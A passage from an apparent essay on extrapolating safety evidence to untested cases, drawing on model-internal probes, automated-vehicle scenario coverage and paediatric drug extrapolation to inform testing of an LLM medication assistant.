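Because the prompts used to measure similarity were harmless, the result isn't simply due to the models refusing the same requests. It supports the view that some failures share a cause in how models represent text. The correlation alone doesn't establish that cause, since similar models often come from the same developer and share training data or methods. It also compares models rather than prompts, so it makes inferring a single model's untested behaviours from similar tested ones more plausible, but doesn't test that inference. If an attack works on one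 model, that is a strong reason to try it on a similar one.

### What a low score is worth

How much a low probe score reduces the estimated risk depends partly on the share of failures the probe catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts fail, and the probe flags 80 of those and 20% of the others. That leaves 20 failures among 7,940 unflagged prompts, a rate of 0.25%, down from 1%. Applying the probe to a new kind of prompt is itself extrapolation, and if it flags only 40% of the failures there, the rate is 0.75%, three times what the assessor assumed. The assessor can't tell this from the scores, because a probe gives every prompt a score, often a confident one, however far the prompt lies from the data used to fit the probe.

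Internal measurements may be more dependable for claims about averages. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 18 modified versions of three open models by how closely their internal states matched the refusal pattern of the official release. Versions with higher scores tended to comply with harmful requests less often (a correlation of 0.93). But on direct harmful requests, one Gemma version matched this pattern less closely than the official release did, yet complied less often in the behavioural test (7.6% against 23.0%). The researchers warn against reading the score as a probability of safety.

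A probe can also predict failures from features that don't cause them, and its predictions may then become unreliable when the wording or subject changes. Researchers can test for this by altering the model's internal state and checking whether its failures change. In *ForeSight*, shifting the internal state away from the direction associated with harm reduced the share of harmful answers from 79.3% to 70.0%. But a random shift reduced it to 74.4%, so about half of the first reduction may have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

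All of these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, which outside assessors often lack. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside a closed one and probing the open one. This brings back the original difficulty for an assessor, because the measurements again come from a different model than the one under test.

If the assessor of the medication assistant had access to the model's internal representations and enough examples of failure, they could train a probe on 11 of the 12 drug classes, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each class. The results would show how much accuracy the probe loses on an unfamiliar class and how much that loss varies between classes. These results would be a reasonable guide to a thirteenth class only if that class differed from the twelve no more than the twelve differ from one another.

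## Measuring how much of the range has been tested: automated driving

Tests on twelve drug classes reveal more about a thirteenth when the twelve cover more of the target range. Engineers who test automated vehicles have ways to describe a target range, measure how much of it their tests have reached (the coverage) and estimate how much of it nobody has seen yet. They needed these methods because the simpler method of driving a very long way and counting crashes proved too slow.

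### Why distance alone was too slow

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. The US then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109, by the zero-failure bound). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles, because the two death rates are low and close together.

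ISO 21448, the international standard on harm that a vehicle causes even though nothing in it has broken, contains the same calculation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, write it as

τ = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate of harm per kilometre, α is the permitted chance of passing a system whose rate is higher than A, and τ is the distance to drive without an incident. The formula assumes that incidents are independent and that the test routes include the situations the car will meet in use. A million incident-free kilometres on dry motorways would satisfy the formula but provide no evidence about driving in snow.

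The evidence is also specific to the version of the car that drove the distance. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can drive billions of failure-free miles for every new vehicle or software update.

Driverless fleets have since covered distances that were not feasible in 2016. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published an analysis in 2025 of 56.7 million miles driven up to that January. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers on comparable roads, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. This is strong evidence about injuries in the places where the cars drove. It could not establish how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers, who would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the rate in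 RAND's calculation. Such evidence also becomes available only after release, so it cannot justify the first journey in a new city or climate.

### From operating conditions to remaining risk

To make an argument before release, manufacturers test scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic such as another car cutting in. Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues (2023), in *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, describe how testers move from a description in words to a test that a simulator can run. With the final step that ISO 21448 adds, the argument for a motorway system might go like this:

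1. Define the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, which engineers call the operational design domain. For example, it may drive on motorways, in daylight, at up to 60 km/h.
2. Describe the types of scenario that occur there in ordinary language, such as "a car from the next lane cuts in". Engineers call these functional scenarios.
3. Give each type parameters with ranges, which turns it into a logical scenario. The gap at the cut-in might run from 5 to 50 metres, and the difference in speed from 0 to 40 km/h.
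4. Choose exact values, such as a gap of 12 metres and a difference of 18 km/h, and run the resulting concrete scenario in simulation, on a test track or on the road.
5. Argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, both in the scenarios the team has identified and in those it has not.

In whole metres and whole km/h, the two ranges give 46 × 41 = 1,886 concrete scenarios for this one type of scenario. Three more parameters with 20 values each would bring the total to about 15 million, so testers have to choose a sample.

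ISO 21448 treats known and unknown scenarios separately. Engineers look for hazardous scenarios in advance, such as low sun shining into a camera, and test the car in each one. They cannot write tests for hazards nobody has thought of, so for unknown scenarios the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long fleet trials, and it requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the car after release.

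Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average rate of harm that a system causes in traffic as a whole. The fifth step needs claims about both. Passing a thousand scenarios is evidence about the risk in each of them. To estimate the average rate of harm, the manufacturer also has to know how often each scenario occurs and how much of traffic the list of scenarios leaves out.

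Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, trace omissions to the start of development. Engineers have gaps in their knowledge of traffic, so their list of requirements is incomplete, and so are the tests they derive from it. Loba and colleagues recommend that manufacturers make separate arguments for how they have reduced the risk and why people should trust the evidence. An assessor of the medication assistant could likewise make one argument about harmful answers and another about whether the judge would have noticed them.

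### Counting pairs and classes

Measuring coverage requires dividing the range into parts. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) divides it by pairs of conditions. In the paper's example, the weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the surface is stone, mud or tarmac, and the road is straight or curvy. There are 9 pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and road shape, and 6 of surface and road shape, making 21 in all. Two images, one of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain, together cover 6 of the 21 pairs, or 29%. Adding an image of a curvy mud road under cloud raises coverage to 9 pairs, or 43%.

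The advantage of pairs appears when there are many conditions. With n conditions of v values each, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2 × v²

For ten conditions with four values each, this is 45 × 16 = 720, while the number of complete combinations is 4^10, or 1,048,576. A single test covers 45 pairs at once:

| What the tests should reach | Total | Reached by one test |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 720 | 45 |
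| Triples of values | 7,680 | 120 |
| Complete combinations | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Thirty well-chosen tests can cover all 720 pairs. They would find a fault that always appears when the road is wet and the sun is low. But they can cover at most 3,600 of the triples, less than half, so they could easily miss a fault that also requires a cyclist. They also leave more than 99.99% of the complete combinations untested. Full pair coverage is a reasonable minimum for a test plan, but it is weak evidence that the remaining million combinations are safe.

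Schallau and colleagues instead count classes of scenario, each defined by a combination of features. A program checks recorded drives for features such as a left turn, oncoming traffic or a pedestrian crossing. Three yes-or-no features make 2³ = 8 classes, and a recorded left turn with both oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing covers one of them, or 12.5%. They arrange the features in a tree, which removes impossible classes such as overtaking on a road with one lane. The program can then list the possible classes that no drive has covered, which is more useful to a tester than the percentage.

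The percentage depends heavily on the list of features. Adding "raining" as a fourth feature makes 16 classes, and the same recording then covers 6.25% of them. A team could also raise its coverage without any more testing by dropping a feature, so a coverage figure means little without the list of features.

Engineers can avoid this temptation by taking the list from outside the project. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large American study of ordinary drivers, including head-on approaches and turns across another car's path. People label some ten-second clips by type, and a large vision-language model is trained on these to label more. A small model is then trained to predict the labels from numbers that the car's perception system has already computed, so counting takes little extra computation. However, labelling errors can hide gaps in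 coverage. If a conflict occurs in one clip in 10,000 and the model wrongly reports it in one clip in 1,000, about ten of every eleven reports are false, and a type that the car has never encountered may look well covered.

None of these measures counts how many times the car drove safely in each part of the range. A single safe run is enough to count a part as covered, although it is very weak evidence.

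### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A list of types can be complete only if someone has seen every type, so it helps to know how long that takes. Suppose traffic contains 100 equally common types and each recording shows one of them at random. Once k types have appeared, the next recording shows a new one with probability (100 − k)/100, so the average wait for it is 100/(100 − k) recordings. Adding up the waits from the first type to the last gives

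100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

Recording every type at least once is an example of the coupon collector's problem. With 100 equally common types, the last one takes 100 recordings on average to appear after all the others have been seen. Real traffic requires many more recordings, because some types are much rarer than others. A type that occurs in one recording in 10,000 takes 10,000 recordings on average to appear, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing.

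In practice nobody knows how many types exist. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, avoids the need to know:

share of future recordings that show an unseen type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of recordings)

The method works because each existing recording can stand in for a future one. When one is set aside, the others lack its type only if that type was recorded exactly once. If 12 of 4,000 recordings are the only ones of their type, about 0.3% of future driving should be of types that nobody has recorded. A fleet that produces a million such recordings a day would then produce about 3,000 of unrecorded types.

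The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen types are, and it holds only for driving like that in the recordings. Betschinske and colleagues describe a related method by Hauer and colleagues for calculating the chance that a type of a given frequency is still missing. If recordings are independent, a type that occurs in one recording in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance (0.999^4000) of being absent from 4,000 recordings. But if the cars never record in snow, even a much larger set of recordings will contain no snow scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues warn that collecting more data may never lead to full coverage if the collection method is inadequate.

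### Between two tested scenarios

Another weakness of coverage is that a car can fail between closely spaced test values. If it handles cut-ins at 12 and 14 metres, concluding that it can handle one at 13 assumes that its behaviour changes smoothly between tested values. Physics supports this assumption for braking, since stopping distance rises steadily with speed, but gives much less support for perception, which usually relies on neural networks. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the strong nonlinearity that makes these networks powerful also allows a slight change in the input to change the output significantly.

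Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022) examined this assumption in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*. According to Schütt and colleagues' summary, Mori's group evaluated a standard neural network for perception at parameter values on a regular grid, then used the results to predict its performance between the grid points. The prediction error was high. It grew with a coarser grid, but below a certain step size a finer grid no longer reduced it. The network's performance fluctuated and contained outliers that could not be seen from the results at neighbouring points, so a scenario-based test could miss them.

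A simple model shows how an error can stop shrinking. Suppose the network fails in a share q of all scenarios, scattered without regard to their neighbours. If testers predict that each untested scenario will go like the nearest tested one, they are wrong whenever exactly one of the two is a failure, which has probability

2q(1 − q)

The step size does not appear in this formula. If q is 2%, the predictions are wrong 3.9% of the time, whether the grid points are a metre or a millimetre apart. If the failures instead form a compact region with a clean edge, predictions go wrong only near the edge, and halving the step roughly halves the error. An assessor can check this by halving the step and measuring the error again. Once the error levels off, closer neighbours provide no better evidence.

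The finding applies to a perception network and not directly to a whole car, which processes many images a second and may recover from a miss in one of them. It still means that smoothness cannot be assumed by default. In their 2025 review, Betschinske and colleagues write that the assumption does not hold in general and cite a survey that found no method for assuring it.

### Random draws, searches and risk slices

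A finer grid is an unreliable remedy, and it also requires many more tests. In a scenario with five parameters, halving every step multiplies the number of tests by about 32. Schütt and colleagues report that Mori and colleagues suggested two alternatives: drawing the parameters at random from a distribution and searching the ranges for bad cases.

Testing on random draws doesn't require the car's performance to change smoothly with gap and speed. If testers draw 3,000 cut-ins from the distribution found in real traffic and the car handles every one, the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate on such cut-ins below 0.1%. This limits the average failure rate, but not the rate at any particular gap and speed.

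An optimisation program can search for the worst cases directly. It might, for example, vary the gap and speed to make the time left before a collision as short as possible. Any crash it finds proves that the scenario is dangerous, but a search without a crash proves little because the program may not have found the most critical scenario, as Schütt and colleagues note. They mention a proposal by Hungar to combine the search with a limit on how fast results can change between neighbouring scenarios. This is the limit L from the medication example, and the scattered outliers in Mori's study would make it hard to justify.

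*DiCriTest* (2025) guides its search with a sensitivity score, which measures how far the vehicle's behaviour diverges after a minor change to the scenario. At times the program makes small changes to known scenarios to find more critical ones nearby, and at other times it explores parts of the parameter space that it has not yet covered. A high score means an assessor should not extend a pass even to closely similar scenarios. The program also compares how the vehicle behaved, because two scenarios with similar parameters can unfold differently once the cars start reacting to each other.

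*Quantiva quantitative verification of autonomous driving* attempts to certify whole areas of the parameter space. It builds a simpler model of how a driving system behaves in a given traffic scenario, proves safety properties of that model, and transfers them to the real system with a stated probability. It then divides the space into safe parts, with different levels of guarantee, and unsafe parts, where it has confirmed a failure. This is close to what an assessor wants, because each guarantee covers untested scenarios. But a probabilistic guarantee allows rare outliers, and the demonstration used simulated traffic.

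Testers can also concentrate on conditions that they already consider dangerous. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, calls these risk slices. The study used 1,000 images from a car's front camera and slices such as night, crowds, small or distant pedestrians, and people partly hidden by vehicles. Each slice has a weight that reflects how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard it makes detection, and how likely a good average is to create false confidence. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. Hüger compared the 200 images with the highest scores to 200 random ones:

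| | Random images | Highest-scoring images |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing a "critical failure" | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Pedestrians the detector missed | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Images with a hidden-pedestrian tag | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Images tagged as night | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The rise from 34.0% to 98.5% is less impressive than it looks. An image counts as a critical failure only if it belongs to at least one slice and the detector missed a pedestrian in it. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so only about 37% of a random sample could count, whereas all 200 of the highest-scoring images could. The detector was so weak that it missed a pedestrian in nearly every image that belonged to a slice.

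In the second row, the detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the supposedly riskier images, probably because a similar detector assigned several of the tags. If that detector detects nobody in an image, it cannot tag the image as containing small or hidden pedestrians, so its worst failures may receive a score of zero. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the tested detector's blind spots.

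The other half of the method is more useful for extending verdicts to untested cases. Hüger reports how well the tests covered each slice next to the results, so readers can see where there is little evidence. The collection contained only two night images, so even if the detector had handled both perfectly, the upper bound on its failure rate at night would have been 78%.

### Putting a figure on the remaining risk

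Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the distance that a manufacturer must drive to quantify the remaining risk. Their running example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision per million kilometres, and the manufacturer wants unnecessary braking to be no more frequent than that. To show this at a significance level of 0.05, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without braking unnecessarily.

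This is too strict, since most unnecessary braking harms nobody. If another vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in half of those, only one case in ten causes a crash. The acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is then ten times higher, and 300,000 kilometres are enough.

The saving depends on the two percentages being accurate for the new system. If they come from an older system, and the new one tends to brake in dense traffic, another vehicle might be close behind in 80% of cases. The required distance would then be 1.2 million kilometres, four times as far. The manufacturer's shortcut therefore relies on an inference from one system to a similar one, and that inference needs its own justification. Betschinske and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a method that splits unnecessary braking into false collision predictions and the share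 of them that trigger the brakes. If that share depends on the system, they know of no established way to adjust a figure from an earlier system.

Scenario tests can supply a figure too. In a method by de Gelder and colleagues, which the review describes, engineers list the types of scenario, estimate how often each occurs per hour, simulate the car's response and add up the expected failures:

expected failures per hour = Σ (occurrences per hour × chance of failure)

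Suppose cut-ins occur twice an hour and one in 10 million causes a crash, while pedestrians step out once in 100 hours and the car hits one in 10,000 of them. Cut-ins contribute 0.2 crashes per million hours and pedestrians contribute 1, so the rarer type accounts for most of the total of 1.2. Now suppose the list omits a type that occurs once in 1,000 hours and causes a crash 1% of the time. It would add 10 crashes per million hours, about eight times as many as the two listed types together, but the calculated total would still be 1.2.

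Betschinske and colleagues conclude that all ten approaches have gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They also looked for a coverage threshold, a percentage at which a set of scenarios counts as complete, and found none in the literature. An engineer can therefore calculate that tests cover 92% of a list of scenario classes, but has no accepted basis for calling that enough.

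### What regulators require

International rules set a standard of behaviour but leave much of the choice of test scenarios to the people who apply it. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It states that an activated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, it proposes simulating scenarios with a model of a human driver and using the result as a benchmark. The regulation gives three example scenarios but doesn't specify in detail which parameters should describe them. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, by de Gelder and Op den Camp, says the choice of parameters has a significant influence. Two manufacturers could therefore test the same type of scenario against different benchmarks.

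*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes tests in which a technical service that checks the car for the authorities selects and varies the specific parameter values. One test checks whether the car can detect small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of its required field of view. Because an outsider sets the exact positions, the manufacturer cannot tune the car to a few known points. This guards against the last of the four premises failing through selection by the developer.

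Schütt and colleagues report that European Union rules that took effect in August 2022 require a minimum set of scenarios wherever they are relevant to the conditions in which the system may operate. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos write in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* that these rules cover four uses of automated driving, and that nobody has a complete overview of the situations a system will meet during its lifetime. The international evaluation framework in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* applies only to limited-access highways, so following it does not readily show that a system is safe on city streets. A UN working group has been developing a broader method that combines simulation, track tests and road tests.

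### Prompts have no agreed axes

Some of this applies directly to LLMs. Suppose the testers of the medication assistant start with the 12 drug classes and 5 kinds of asker, then add four attributes with three values each, such as the user's language and whether the question mentions another medicine. This gives 4,860 combinations but only 318 pairs of values, so the 600 questions could cover every pair several times. Listing the pairs that no question contains would take a few minutes and might expose obvious gaps.

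But there is much less basis for choosing which attributes to test in an LLM than in driving. The gap and the speed difference at a cut-in determine whether a car can stop in time, so engineers have a physical reason to measure them. No comparable theory identifies which attributes of a prompt determine whether an LLM will answer safely. In the arithmetic tests, most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7, which nobody would have listed as a condition in advance. Physics also constrains what a car does between two tested speeds, and Mori's results concern the neural network that interprets the car's surroundings. An LLM's answer comes entirely from a neural network, with no such physical constraint.

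Developers of LLMs also know less about exposure. Before a new driving system reaches the road, traffic statistics and recorded drives show how often other cars cut in. The developer of a new assistant has to guess what people will ask, and users change their questions as they learn what it seems good at. Once the assistant is in use, its logs can fill part of this gap, and the Good-Turing estimate applies to them as it does to recorded drives. The result depends on how the developer sorts the conversations. If 4,000 conversations sorted by drug contain 12 drugs that appear only once, about 0.3% of future conversations should concern a drug that nobody has asked about. The same conversations might contain 400 drug combinations that appear only once, and sorting by combination would then raise the unseen share to 10%. The second figure is the relevant one for interactions between medicines.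 Neither figure applies to an attacker who looks for questions that nobody has asked.

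## Arguing from a shared cause: extrapolation in medicine

Medical researchers have much of the causal knowledge that testers of LLMs lack. They can often trace how a drug reaches the blood, which molecule it acts on and how the body removes it, and then check whether those steps are the same in another group of patients. Such comparisons are especially useful for children, because many diseases are rare in childhood and a trial is hard to justify when doctors already have good reason to expect a particular result. Companies therefore usually test a drug in adults first and then argue about how much of the result applies to children.

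The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) sets out how to make that argument. ICH is an international council in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The guideline took effect in the European Union in January 2025. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) offers the same recommendations as non-binding guidance.

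### From adults to children

The guideline calls the group that supplies the data the reference population and the group that needs a verdict the target population. A company's argument from one to the other has four steps:

1. Compare the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response to treatment in the two populations, using all relevant evidence, whether favourable or not.
2. List what is still unknown and how much each gap matters.
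3. Plan studies that will fill the gaps.
4. Run the studies, check the assumptions against the results, and revise the comparison and the plan where necessary.

To compare the disease in two populations, the company looks at its causes, how doctors diagnose it and how it develops. The populations may differ overall but match in a subgroup. Heart failure, for example, usually has different causes in children than in adults, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy (a stretched, weakened heart muscle) is similar in both. A company can therefore extrapolate only for patients with that condition.

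The pharmacology covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and what the drug does to its target. Body weight generally has the most influence on drug levels in a child's blood, but in newborns and infants organ immaturity also matters. The response to treatment can differ even when blood levels match. For example, a drug that acts only on a receptor that does not exist in the first six months of life will not help a baby of that age.

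Companies used to classify extrapolation as full, partial or none. EMA's guideline drops these labels and treats similarity as a matter of degree, so the studies a company needs depend on the remaining gaps in the evidence. When there is strong evidence that the disease and the response to treatment are similar in adults and children, as for infections and some kinds of epileptic seizure, the company may only have to find the dose that gives children the blood levels that worked in adults, which is called exposure matching. When more doubt remains, the company may need a randomised trial in children.

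Such steps can extend a conclusion a long way. According to *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval*, the FDA decided that companies could meet its requirements for one form of juvenile arthritis by studying how children's bodies handle the drug and relying on adult trials for evidence of benefit. It then advised that data from children with that disease or with psoriasis, combined with adult trials, could support a drug for juvenile psoriatic arthritis without a separate study of the drug's levels in the blood. It has decided drug by drug for juvenile spondyloarthritis, which affects the spine and nearby joints.

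Exposure matching also requires a definition of what counts as a match. The FDA's Burckart reports in *Pediatric Extrapolation in FDA Submissions* that only 8% of such trials had set their acceptance criteria in advance, and that some exposure-matching studies in infants failed. Under the new guideline, companies should set the criteria beforehand, but there is no single boundary for all drugs, because a difference in exposure that is harmless for one drug may be dangerous for another.

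During the consultation on the draft guideline, the European drug industry's federation, EFPIA, complained that the draft failed to explain how to assess similarity. EFPIA proposed a test in its comments, which appear in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH guideline E11A on pediatric extrapolation* (2022). A company would use adult data to build a model that predicts a patient's outcome from the level of the drug in the blood and other risk factors, such as how severe the disease was at the start. It would then test the claim of similarity by using the model to predict the outcomes of children who had taken the drug and comparing the predictions with what happened.

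### Benefit is easier to extend than safety

Since 1994, American rules have allowed companies to extrapolate a drug's benefit to children, but companies have still had to submit additional safety information from children where needed. One of Burckart's slides is headed "Pediatric Safety is Not Extrapolated". In the talk *ICH E11A*, Yao, the FDA official who was rapporteur of the group that wrote the guideline, makes the weaker claim that safety "cannot be fully extrapolated".

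The guideline itself goes a little further. It states that regulators generally considered extrapolation of safety unacceptable in the past, but it now allows companies to consider it. Adult data can help determine how much safety data to collect from children and what kind. The company must thoroughly justify any conclusion that the adult safety data apply to children, and some specific questions about children may remain even then. The company can skip further safety studies before approval if there is confidence that the existing data are sufficient and answer the relevant safety questions. An older companion guideline, still in use, is more cautious. One respondent to the consultation quoted its statement that additional safety data from children "are usually required".

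The guideline's example of a harm that calls for data from children is slower growth in those who take corticosteroids before puberty. No adult trial could reveal this harm, however large, because adults have stopped growing. EMA also lists four situations in which companies should give extra consideration to collecting safety data from children:

- The drug is a new molecule in a new class of drugs.
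- The drug has known effects, on its intended target or elsewhere, that raise age-related safety concerns.
- Adults had significant side effects that would be especially important in children.
- The gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is narrow.

Some of this evidence, particularly on long-term effects, may come after approval. Under the guideline, companies should give a clinical reason for the size of the safety dataset rather than pick an arbitrary number of children.

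Benefit and safety are treated differently for good reason. A company that extrapolates a drug's benefit to children argues that one known process will work again. To extrapolate safety, it must argue that no process will cause serious harm in children, including processes nobody has identified. Serious harms are also often rare, so a study large enough to confirm the benefit may be far too small to detect them. A safety verdict on an LLM is likewise the harder kind of claim, because it has to rule out serious harm from unidentified processes too.

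### How much weight the adults should have

When the children's data are too few to stand alone, statisticians can borrow, which means adding data from adults at full or reduced weight. The following example is invented. In trials of a new drug, 8 of 1,000 adults had a serious adverse event, and so did none of 40 children. The statistician starts from a uniform prior, which treats every risk between 0 and 100% as equally likely before any data arrive. This has the same effect on the estimate as adding two imaginary patients, one with an event and one without. If each adult counts as a fraction w of a child, the estimated risk in children is

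(1 + 8w) / (42 + 1,000w)

The choice of w has a large effect on the result:

| Weight of each adult | Adults count as | Estimated risk in children | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no borrowing) | 0 patients | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| One fifth | 200 patients | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 (full borrowing) | 1,000 patients | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The three rows use the same 40 children, so the difference between the upper limits of 7.0% and 1.4% comes entirely from the adults. The weight expresses how similar the statistician believes adults and children are. Even at one-fifth weight, the adults count for five times as many patients as the children. The EMA therefore wants companies to report how many patients the borrowed information is equivalent to, and to show an analysis of the children alone.

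Data from forty children can barely test whether the weight is right. If the children's true risk were the same as the adults', 0.8%, the chance of seeing no events would be 0.992^40, or 73%. It would still be 52% at twice the adult risk, and 20% at five times. Someone who initially thought an equal risk and a doubled one were equally likely would, after seeing no events, be only 58% confident that the risks were equal.

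Some methods let the data adjust the weight. In one that the guideline describes, the statistician mixes a prior based on the adults with one that ignores them, and the children's results shift the balance between the two. Suppose each prior starts with a weight of 50%, and the one that ignores the adults is the uniform prior. If none of 40 children has an event, the weight on the adult-based prior rises to 97% and the estimate falls to 0.9%, almost the same as with full borrowing.

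This result comes from the weakness of the alternative, so it is not strong evidence that children resemble adults. A uniform prior treats a risk of 90% as just as likely as a risk of 1%, and 40 children without an event are strong evidence against most of that range. They are only weak evidence against a doubled risk, which is what a doctor would worry about. The guideline warns that a second prior that is too vague can put substantial weight on implausible values and distort the borrowing.

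Working backwards from the decision is more transparent. If a regulator wanted the upper limit to be below 2%, each adult would have to count as about 0.3 of a child. Pharmacologists can then discuss whether adults and children are similar enough to justify that weight. The guideline calls this a tipping point analysis and describes it for conclusions about benefit, but it works equally well for harm.

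Even a drug that affects children and adults in the same way may not produce the same event rates. *Comparison of nuisance parameters in pediatric versus adult randomized trials* examined control groups, whose patients did not receive the treatment under study. In 135 comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes, the rates in children were on average 10% lower than in adults (95% interval 2% to 17% lower). Those outcomes measured benefit rather than harm, but applying adults' raw rates of harm to children carries the same risk of error. A statistician can avoid part of that error by borrowing from the adult data how much the drug changes the rate of harm, instead of the rate itself.

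### The same receptor on different cells

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells, a type of immune cell. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who took over the men's care, reports that all six had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. The two volunteers who received a placebo were unaffected.

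The men received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. This was one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, which had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram once a week for four weeks (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*).

The developer had good reason to choose monkeys. TGN1412 binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, and it bound about equally well to the monkey and human versions. Attarwala cites a later claim that the receptors differed slightly at the binding site. But *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of the receptor in the 25 monkeys sequenced was identical to the human one, and that the antibody bound similarly to T cells from both species. The monkey cells, however, lacked the calcium signal that the antibody triggers in human T cells.

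The assumption about the response to treatment was wrong. Later laboratory work suggested that the cause was one kind of T cell, the CD4 effector memory cell, which carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys used for testing. The antibody could therefore activate these cells in people but not in the monkeys, and the activated cells released large amounts of inflammatory signalling proteins (cytokines). This may not be the whole explanation, since *Living in LALA land* argues that researchers underestimated the role of another set of receptors, which bind the antibody's other end.

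A margin of 500 protects people who are somewhat more sensitive than monkeys, but it offers much less protection if people have a route to harm that monkeys lack. Cytokine levels had risen moderately in the treated monkeys, and Attarwala lists this among the findings that should have prompted more caution. The staff also gave the infusions ten minutes apart, which left too little time to see how the first volunteer reacted before treating the last.

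The antiviral drug fialuridine failed differently. Attarwala reports that animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and that 43 patients treated for two or four weeks had shown no sign of liver damage on initial examination. In a longer trial, a patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the treatment, but more patients fell ill. Five died, and two others survived only after liver transplants.

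The mistaken assumption here was that four weeks of treatment were similar enough to thirteen. When researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B, the animals did well for eight weeks and developed the same kind of injury from about week twelve. So a longer animal test could have revealed the danger. Testers who ask an assistant one question at a time similarly assume that its answers are enough like its behaviour in long conversations.

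### How often adult findings have held in children

These failures became famous because they were disasters, so they are poor evidence of how often extrapolation fails. *Safety of Medical Interventions in Children Versus Adults* (Lathyris, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2014) looked for a rate by comparing harms in children and adults across published trials of the same treatments. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 12 of 165 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about eight such results, so this is weak evidence of real differences.

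It is also weak evidence of similarity. In 36% of the comparisons, the treatment's estimated effect on the harm differed at least twofold between children and adults. The data could rule out a twofold difference in only 18%. Lathyris and colleagues conclude that extrapolation from adults to children "may be tenuous".

The record for benefits is larger but harder to interpret. In *Extrapolation of adult data and other data in pediatric drug-development programs* (2011), Dunne and colleagues at the FDA reviewed studies of 166 products submitted between 1998 and 2008. According to Burckart's summary, the FDA relied on some extrapolation of benefit for 137 of the products. For 67 of these, it still asked for one trial large enough to show a benefit in children, and 35 then gained a new or wider approved use. The other 32 did not, although the adult evidence had seemed relevant enough to replace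 a second trial. Some of those trials may have failed because of a wrong dose or too few patients rather than because children respond differently.

For ten products, the FDA trusted the similarity enough to ask only for blood levels and safety data from children. Nine of them gained a new or wider use. This better record shows that regulators usually accepted the argument, but it does not show how often the argument was true, because without trials of benefit in children there was little chance of proving the assumption wrong.

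Regulators have widely accepted extrapolation. Schneider (2023), in *Study*, a news report on a later analysis, says that more than 63% of American labelling changes for children between 2015 and 2021 used some extrapolation. Nguyen and Burckart, in *Change in Pediatric Extrapolation of Efficacy from Adults*, found that between 2015 and 2020 the FDA used partial extrapolation less and more often chose full extrapolation or none. Extrapolation is not limited to children. Feldman, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals*, examined 105 new drugs and found that the FDA had approved 21 of them for patients who differed from those in the main trials, most often in the severity of their disease. They recommend close monitoring after approval.

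### The extrapolator's circle

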